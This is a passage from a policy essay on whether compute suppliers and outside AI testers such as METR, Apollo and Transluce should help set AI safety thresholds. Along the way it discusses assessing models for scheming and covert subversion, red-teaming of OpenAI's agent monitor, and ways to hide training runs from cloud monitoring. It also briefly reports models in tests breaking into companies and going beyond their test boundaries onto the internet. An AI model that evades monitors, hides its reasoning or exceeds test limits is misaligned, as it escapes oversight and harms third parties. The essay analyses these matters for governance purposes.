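There is no public evidence that this right is in the contract. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not include it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Later that month, SpaceX described the agreements in its flotation filing. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, sets a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. Neither that passage nor the terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes from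 SpaceX's June prospectus and Anthropic's October flotation filing include a condition about harm.

The contracts could still contain a term that neither company has disclosed. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements, SpaceX replied that the rules did not require it to. One of its reasons was that either party could end them on 90 days' notice, "without adverse contractual consequences".

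A separate harm condition matters less than it sounds, because that clause lets SpaceX give notice without a reason. SpaceX could end the lease because Claude had hurt people, because Grok needed the chips, or because Musk had fallen out with Anthropic again. A harm condition would mainly let SpaceX end the lease faster, and do so during periods when neither side may give notice.

Those periods have changed. On 28 May, Musk described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Taken literally and counted from the announcement, those terms would have allowed an exit at the end of January 2027. Under the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, either side could give notice after three months, which meant an exit in early November 2026. The two versions agree if Musk's 180 days included the notice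 period.

Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if supplies became "super tight". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* also interpreted the short term as a way for SpaceX to recover the machines if it needed them for Grok. This reason is commercial and unrelated to harm to humanity.

By October, the companies had enlarged the deal and committed themselves for longer. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Neither side may give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest possible exits are in April and at the end of May of that year.

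If SpaceX had decided on 1 December 2026 that Claude was dangerous, it would have had to keep supplying Anthropic for at least four more months, unless a separate harm condition applied. Even if SpaceX could have given notice that day, Anthropic could have completed a two-month training run with a month to spare. The notice period protects a customer from sudden disruption, but it also makes the clause a poor way to cut off supply in an emergency.

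On the public evidence, the lease does not put SpaceX on any of the five rungs. Musk got a briefing before he agreed to the lease, but nothing published gives SpaceX a right to be informed about Anthropic's thresholds, to be consulted on them or to vote on them. SpaceX can end the lease by giving notice, as many landlords can.

If the reclaim right exists, it is closest to the fourth rung but more drastic. Musk mentioned neither a time limit nor a body that would decide what happens next. It would fall short of the fifth rung because SpaceX would not be writing Anthropic's thresholds, though Anthropic might well adjust them to satisfy SpaceX.

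### A vague condition in a rival's hands

Musk did not define "harm humanity", and Willison presumed that Musk would decide what it meant. Little inside SpaceX would stop him. He is its chief executive and chairman, and SpaceX told investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes after the company went public.

The phrase could cover a terrorist using Claude to build a biological weapon, Claude's break-ins at three companies during hacking tests, job losses from automation, or answers that Musk finds politically offensive. Anthropic cannot design safeguards to meet a standard it will learn only after failing it. Willison called the condition a new supply-chain risk for the company. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and attributed his remaining doubt to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

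Defenders of a role for suppliers could reply that this is a problem with one badly worded condition. A contract could specify a threshold and who judges whether a model has crossed it. Under the October 2025 agreement, if OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent expert panel must verify the claim. A similar panel could rule on a safety threshold. Most developers would probably find this much fairer, though the panel would then make the key judgment and the supplier would only enforce it.

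A clearer condition would not remove the conflict of interest. SpaceX is training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a second data centre where Anthropic also rents capacity. Google supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and the October 2025 agreement leaves Microsoft free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. A supplier that forced a rival to pause would set the rival back and recover scarce chips, so it would be tempted to find a safety reason for doing so.

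Such a supplier would also lose money. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Losing that revenue is a strong deterrent against cutting Anthropic off on a pretext but, unfortunately, also against doing so for a good reason. The deterrent is weaker either way if SpaceX is right that it could easily find other customers for the data centre.

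As judges, competitors have the advantage of understanding frontier models. A specialised data-centre operator such as CoreWeave has less reason to sabotage a customer, but it may also know less about which models are dangerous.

### Moving to another cloud

A developer with several suppliers can keep operating if one of them refuses to provide compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years. The money will go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as SpaceX. OpenAI has also become less dependent on a single supplier. Azure was its exclusive cloud in 2023, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's compute in the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI still committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services under that agreement.

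How much one refusal achieves depends on the size of the training run. Imagine a developer that rents 100 units of computing power, 25 from each of four clouds:

- If a dangerous run needs 20 units and the cloud hosting it refuses to continue, the developer can move the run to another cloud and give its customers a slower service. The run continues, and the cloud that objected has lost the business.
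- If the run needs 90 units and the developer can spread it across all four clouds, a single refusal leaves only 75. The run has to stop until the developer finds more capacity.

Compute providers have the most leverage over the largest training runs, which also worry people most. For smaller runs, several cloud providers would have to refuse together, and competition authorities might object to that.

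Switching is also slower than the example suggests. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Anthropic's capacity deals across three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and the Nvidia chips at Colossus. Software written for one kind may need considerable work to run well on another. Some of the capacity does not exist yet, including about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips that Anthropic is due to receive between 2027 and 2031. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for the next three, six and twelve months. A refusal could therefore delay a determined developer even if it could not stop one, but someone else would have to use that time to make a decision.

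Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and SpaceX, are harder to constrain because no outside cloud company can refuse to host their training runs. Strict conditions on rented compute would put companies such as Anthropic at a disadvantage and give every developer a reason to build its own data centres. Building them takes years and a great deal of money, so suppliers would not lose their leverage quickly. But their conditions would still exempt some of the largest developers, which makes them a poor substitute for a safety rule that covers every developer.

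### What a cut-off would stop

If SpaceX took back Colossus, Anthropic's customers would probably suffer before any training stopped. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity is mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lifted its five-hour usage caps for most paying subscribers when it announced the deal. Without the machines, Anthropic might have to bring the caps back while it continued training new models elsewhere.

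Cutting inference makes sense if a released model is already doing damage. But Anthropic would choose which services to shrink, and it could keep the harmful model running on another cloud. Businesses that rely on Claude for harmless work would bear much of the burden.

A cut-off could also interrupt safety work. Developers need computing power to test models for dangerous abilities, run the filters that block misuse and investigate incidents. A developer that suddenly lost access might find it harder to fix the fault that led its supplier to cut it off.

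The best reply is that a supplier does not have to cut off everything. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training without shutting down its existing services. A supplier could similarly suspend one training run without disrupting tests or customers, but it would need to know which run was which. A cloud company might be able to find this out by monitoring its own machines, but it would be simpler for the developer to tell it. A hold right would therefore be hard to use well without the right to be informed, the most modest right on the ladder.

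## The case for giving testing providers a say

The case for giving testing providers a say in safety objectives rests mainly on their knowledge. They already have much of the information that a cloud company would need to make good use of a hold right. Some of them read a developer's internal documents, question its staff and examine unreleased models.

METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests frontier models, have publicly argued for deeper outside scrutiny of developers, and METR has also called for timely publication. The argument below is a reconstruction that goes further and would give testing providers a say over the thresholds themselves.

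### What testers know

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. According to METR, Anthropic supplied non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A year later, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing, using internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Few people outside Anthropic could have checked either piece of work.

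Testers also know what a given piece of evidence can show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A threshold that depended on this survey would have been of little use, however sensibly it was worded.

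Sometimes a threshold applies to the wrong thing. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It proposes that outsiders also assess the training run to learn how it shaped the model. They would study saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the tasks it practised on, the reward signals it received, and the developer's response to any warning signs. If Apollo is right, a scheming model could meet an objective that only requires the finished model to pass tests.

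*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions behind AI evaluations, including that the evaluators have thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that success or failure on a test task indicates what would happen in the real world, and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart argue that many of these cannot yet be well justified, and that regulation should require developers to declare and defend them. Someone who writes a threshold without knowing about these weaknesses may demand evidence that no test can provide.

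Testers' reputations are also at stake. If a developer picks both the question and the pass mark, a tester can end up endorsing a conclusion it does not believe. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had set a pass mark of 90% and asked an outside tester to check the figure, the tester would have had to report a pass. Yet the tester might reasonably think that 90% was far too low, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Whatever the tester thought of the pass mark, OpenAI could announce that outside experts had confirmed its result.

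A tester could protect itself by publishing its reservations, if its contract allows it. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

### Testing a developer's claims

Many outside assessments now begin with a developer's claim about a model. The developer offers evidence for the claim, and the tester examines whether that evidence is good enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, lists confirmation as one of three main functions of outside assessment. It also says that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful result, which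 leaves developers to choose both.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR grades each major claim on three dimensions, starting with whether the developer has supplied adequate information. It tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see. It did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out of the published report.

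The method forces a developer to make specific claims. A tester can look for signs that a model tried to disable a monitor last month, but nobody can test whether the model is "safe". However, whoever picks the claims also decides what testers won't examine.

Apollo is about to use the method at OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement at length, including four claims for Apollo to assess:

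1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. Suppose Apollo finds no subversion in the tests or in internal use, but also finds that a model could hide its reasoning. The clean results on the second and third claims would then be much less reassuring, because Apollo might have missed the behaviour it was looking for.

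The claims also set no passing standard, such as how hard a red team must try before its failure to elicit subversion counts, or how often a monitor must catch a model's bad intentions. Apollo can apply its own standard when it writes its report, but the announced terms that thezvi quotes are about access and disclosure, and none of them requires OpenAI to act if a claim fails.

### METR inside Anthropic

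In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story that The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

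The developers feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of anyone's report.

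On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with three tiers of access, which NDTV describes:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
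- In the third, evaluators have access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier. METR was the only evaluator in this tier when Anthropic announced it.

Six METR researchers work inside Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that a model won't behave as its developers intend).

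A METR researcher who heard about a worrying incident could therefore question the engineers involved, look for records of it in Anthropic's systems and write up what happened. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. METR can then say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

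Some information stays protected, though Reuters' accounts differ slightly on how. In NDTV's version, METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged material and "certain" details of architecture as material that Anthropic may redact. The difference would matter in an investigation, because a researcher can take account of information she has read even if she may not publish it.

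METR made its own proposals to developers the day before. It asked them to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. It also described how outsiders should study unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

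Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to this. Anthropic told Reuters it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it already knew, that they control their methods, evaluation criteria and conclusions. So METR can choose which of Anthropic's claims to examine and decide whether the evidence is good enough. This control does not necessarily let METR change the level of risk at which Anthropic must stop, and none of the reported terms requires Anthropic to stop if METR finds the evidence inadequate.

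SecureBio's position is weaker because its review covers a chapter that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic must approve the result before the public sees it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ a good deal between the four:

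- **Apollo** will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use of the models and the detectability of subversion.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
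- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment late in training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, and help to find and fix faults. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

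OpenAI will redact confidential information before the assessors publish. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI to attest formally that this happened, or it can confirm it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo cannot get the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

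Apollo also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it talks to. If an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about management might well keep quiet.

Altman had pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI had recently dismissed Korbak and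 two other safety researchers, so he is hardly neutral, but he knows better than most what the investigators could see.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

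The agreements do not meet the pledge on any ordinary reading of "employee-like", since employees don't usually need permission to talk to their colleagues. METR's position at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer much more. Still, thezvi welcomes the agreements as useful work with credible partners, while holding that they fall short of what Altman promised. This seems fair, because OpenAI could have done nothing, and METR's freedom to follow its own leads within a very large training run may prove valuable.

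What the assessments cover matters more to the question of who sets objectives than the missing Slack access. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore find a fault in one of OpenAI's tests without learning whether that fault should have stopped a release. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results inform release decisions. If the contract guaranteed that information, Transluce would be on the lowest rung.

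### Publishing a finding and acting on it

The right to publish is very different from the right to decide, but the two are easy to confuse because companies have so firmly resisted giving up control over publication. An episode in November 2026 shows the difference.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff disagreed on some points. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

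Her opinion did not count as a finding under the policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. METR could say publicly that a threshold appeared to have been crossed, but Anthropic would decide whether it had been and what to do about it.

The published evidence was also incomplete. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help competitors go faster, which would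 worsen the risk METR was worried about.

This is a serious argument against the hope that publication can replace a formal say. The more directly a finding explains how to build a dangerous system, the stronger the reason to withhold it from the public. METR had seen redacted material that outsiders had not. A confidential right to be consulted, or to vote, would let METR use that knowledge without publishing it.

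The November report came from a project that began before METR's embedded arrangement, and McCandlish stressed that the two were separate. The newer publication terms might lead to fewer redactions, but they would not give METR's conclusions any more force under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can write a critical report, but it relies on Anthropic, or somebody with power over Anthropic, to act on it.

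Publication can still have considerable influence, because attorneys general, investors, legislators and the developer's own staff read these reports. Control over a report therefore matters even when edits leave the main facts intact. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions had not changed, but the edits might still affect how alarming those conclusions seem to a reader.

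A developer could also give a tester power without letting it speak publicly. For example, it could promise not to release a model until METR was satisfied, but forbid METR to explain its objections publicly. The public would then be unable to inspect the safeguard. Good publication rights would make it easier to see whether testers were using any new power well.

### Stopping a dangerous test

There is firmer support for the narrower claim that whoever runs a dangerous test should be able to set its limits and stop it. The tester can do this without a view on how much risk society should accept from frontier AI, because it only has to recognise that its own test might hurt someone, as the tests in Irregular's environment did.

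As models improve, it becomes more important that someone can decide during a test whether to stop it. When tests by two outside partners went beyond their intended boundaries, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to configurations and controls and partly to the advancing capabilities of recent models. Limits that looked adequate when the parties agreed on them can be inadequate by the time the test is running. If the tester has to wait for the developer's permission to stop, the model may reach another company's database before that permission arrives.

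A tester that runs a model in its own environment can usually stop the test, but it may not be protected from the consequences. Suppose Irregular has two days to run its simulations before a release but stops after 12 hours because the model has found a way onto the internet. If its contract treats the missing results as late work, Irregular loses money for acting responsibly. And if the developer can release the model anyway, stopping the test removes a source of evidence without delaying the release.

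A useful right would therefore also need to protect the tester from penalties for stopping in good faith and prevent the developer from treating an unfinished test as a pass. The second term would affect safety objectives, because it makes a completed test a condition of release. The effect would be modest, since the developer could still choose the pass mark and ask another tester to finish the work.

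Control is more complicated when testers work on a developer's live systems. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, finished a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI must also be able to stop a test like that, because its own systems are at risk.

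The tester should not always have the final say on limits either. AISI had the authority to set the limits of its own test, and it gave the models too much freedom on the internet. A sensible rule would let either side tighten the limits or stop the test, but require both to agree to loosen them. Bystanders would still have no say, and would depend on at least one side being careful.

### Mandate, methods and access

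One objection to giving testers more say than this is that nobody elected them. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. Its skill at measuring what a model can do does not entitle it to decide how much danger the public should accept, just as designing breathalysers does not entitle a chemist to set the drink-driving limit.

Testers can reply that nobody elected Altman or Amodei either, which weakens the developers' claim to decide alone but doesn't establish the testers' own. A better reply is that the chemist should have some part in the decision. If her device cannot reliably distinguish two levels of alcohol, a law that depends on the difference will not work, so legislators should ask her before they write it. By the same reasoning, a developer should have to consult testers before it adopts or changes a threshold, and explain publicly why if it rejects their advice. Expertise supports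 the second rung well, but it supports a vote much less, because a vote covers how much risk is acceptable as well as whether measuring it is practical.

Government institutes have a better claim to speak for the public, although a British institute's mandate does not extend to the Americans or Australians a model might harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, notes that evaluators differ in their positions and interests. A rule that gave "testers" a vote would cover donor-funded laboratories, commercial security companies and state agencies, whose claims to authority are quite different.

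The methods are also immature. Redwood Research published an analysis arguing that current alignment assessments are weaker evidence than they may appear. A clean result is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a misaligned model. For that, the model must be unable to evade the tests, and training must not have accidentally hidden the bad behaviour while leaving its cause in place.

How much a clean test result reveals depends on how often the tests catch misaligned models. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, it reduces the chance to about 7%, so the tester has learned little. Nobody knows the real detection rate for the most capable models.

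Testers also have far more material than they can read. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says of METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

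Part of the answer is that developers depend on the same young science, so a bad test is no better when they run it themselves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions.

Weak tests are also less of a problem when a tester uses them to block a release than when it uses them to certify a model as safe. In the example above, the tests catch only 30% of misaligned models, so a pass is weak evidence of safety, but a failure would be conclusive. Real tests do raise false alarms, so a failure is a reason to pause and investigate rather than to abandon the model. Immature methods are therefore a good argument against letting a tester declare a model safe, but a weaker one against letting it briefly delay a release while somebody checks a bad result.

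The last objection is that testers with power over releases might get less access. Testers see internal evidence largely because developers allow it, and developers choose their testers. A company that expected METR to block a release might show METR less or choose a more accommodating tester. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a project that any participating company could leave at any time, for any reason. Fewer companies might have taken part if METR had also asked for a veto.

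Developers have some legitimate reasons to be nervous about giving testers a say, since the more a tester has to know to make decisions, the more it can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

The events of October suggest that companies' resistance can weaken. Anthropic was reportedly seeking strict editorial control on 5 October and gave up its veto over METR's findings within ten days. But granting a tester publication rights constrains a developer much less than granting it a veto would, and even those rights took hard negotiation. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

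A developer that objects to a tester's hold can retaliate by withdrawing the tester's access, because access is optional. The White House Accord that several developers signed in September provides for independent assessments but does not specify how they should work, and it is not legally binding. A law requiring developers to admit qualified testers would prevent this kind of retaliation. Without such a law, a tester that pushes for a veto risks losing the access it needs to give an informed opinion.

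## The case for limiting providers to checking and enforcing

Compute and testing providers could do a great deal for AI safety without deciding how much risk is acceptable. A legislature or regulator would set the objective, testers would check whether a developer had met it, and cloud companies would refuse to serve a developer that had not. METR would need no public mandate, because it would not be deciding how much risk the public bears. SpaceX could not cut off a rival for breaking a condition that only Musk can interpret.

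Checkers are also useful to people who disagree about the objective. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted, confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could help limit escalation between states. Two governments that disagree about how fast AI should advance may each still want to know whether the other's claims are true.

Researchers described such roles in some detail for cloud companies in 2024 and for auditors in January 2026. They argue that providers should take on these roles, but not that providers should never do more, so the case for limiting them to these roles is partly a reconstruction.

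### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and a regulator. The companies would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules. Airlines do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding under government rules.

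Suppose a law required a developer to get approval for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations. (A 2023 US executive order used this figure as its threshold for reporting a run.) The cloud company's work would look roughly like this:

- It would record who the customer was, how many chips the customer used and for how long. Cloud companies already collect most of this for billing.
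- It would verify the job by asking the customer to declare its purpose, comparing the declaration with measurements from the machines, and asking to see the approval.
- It would enforce the law by withholding the chips until the customer produced the approval. It could also slow a job, stop it or close the account.
- It would guard its buildings, machines and network so that nobody could steal the model. Heim and colleagues think current measures probably stop opportunistic thieves but are "almost certainly inadequate" against hackers with a state behind them.

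The power to withhold chips resembles the hold right on the fourth rung, except that the regulator decides in advance what triggers the withholding. Heim and colleagues want formal rules for when a developer may use compute at a given scale, and an appeals process. They also want regulators to spot-check cloud companies and perhaps license them.

They also suggest that a cloud company could add safety conditions to its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. The company would then be setting an objective as well as enforcing it, much as Musk did when he claimed a right to reclaim Colossus. Anyone who wants to stop cloud companies from setting objectives would have to limit those terms to restating public rules.

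### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a fair amount about a customer without reading its code or data. It has billing records, which the customer can hardly falsify. It can also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines, and some companies track how busy each chip is.

These measurements are most useful for estimating how much computing a customer has done. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would require about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at about a third of their peak speed. A customer that rented 5,000 of those chips for 90 days could not have come close to that total on that cloud, whatever it used them for.

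A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it across several clouds. It might rent 60,000 chips from one cloud for 30 days, then move the partly trained model to a second cloud and a third. Each cloud would record only a third of the total compute. But a cloud that also tracked the rate of use would notice that the customer had enough chips to cross the threshold in three months. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that cloud companies estimate both the total compute a customer uses and the rate of use, and suggest that the companies share some information with one another.

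Providers find it harder to tell what kind of job a customer is running. A frontier training run in 2024 probably had a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. Researchers trained software on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, and it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial cloud provider would match that accuracy, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups.

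Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. A cloud company might host 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are training runs that the law covers. If its software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would flag nine or ten of the covered runs and about 50 other jobs. Roughly five of every six reports to the regulator would be false alarms. The company could investigate each flagged job before reporting it, but that would take time and the customer's cooperation.

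The pattern also changes as training methods change. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could probably recognise large-scale inference and the initial training of a large model on huge amounts of data. But developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, where the model's practice attempts are inference, so from outside this training may look much like serving customers. A developer could also disguise its jobs, though this would probably slow them down.

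Compute providers cannot verify some facts without access to the customer's code or data, including which model is running, what data went into it and whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing may eventually help them do so. Some chips have a sealed area that can confirm a fact about a job, such as a test result, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully proved these techniques in commercial use.

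A cloud company can easily close an account but cannot pick out one dangerous model within it. It could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule based on OpenAI's definition of Critical, which depends on what a model can do.

### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and in higher-risk cases who ultimately owns them. The 2023 executive order began to apply this idea to computing by calling for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The US Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024.

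Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American developers, since they could just as well build a dangerous model. They would have checked only customers using frontier-scale compute, whereas the government's proposal covered every foreign customer of an American cloud provider. Critics complained about the government proposal's effects on privacy and competition.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and it is unclear what happened to the 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department has since issued a different rule. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, this interim final rule is dated 16 November 2026, took effect on 19 November, and applies to chips in data centres outside the United States. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s. If a data centre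 does not answer know-your-customer questions, officials treat it as potentially in violation.

This rule is meant to slow Chinese AI development. It includes no questions about model safety, and for now it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Its questions about customers could serve a safety objective, but no one has given them that purpose. Commerce will also review licence applications case by case without stating which factors it will consider, so officials will decide much of the policy as they go. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule at all, so a cloud company that reports a violation may see no action taken.

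### The constitutional objection

Compelled monitoring could conflict with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. This objection is reconstructed from older Supreme Court cases about other industries.

A private company can count as the government's agent when the law makes it carry out a search. In 1989 the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways ran under federal rules, although it upheld the tests. A law that forced cloud companies to read developers' code would face a similar challenge.

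A law about billing records would be safer, but a court could still strike it down. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show the police their guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2015 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The hotels had not challenged their duty to keep the registers. By analogy, a law could probably require a cloud company to record who rented 60,000 chips, but it should let the company contest a demand for those records before handing them over.

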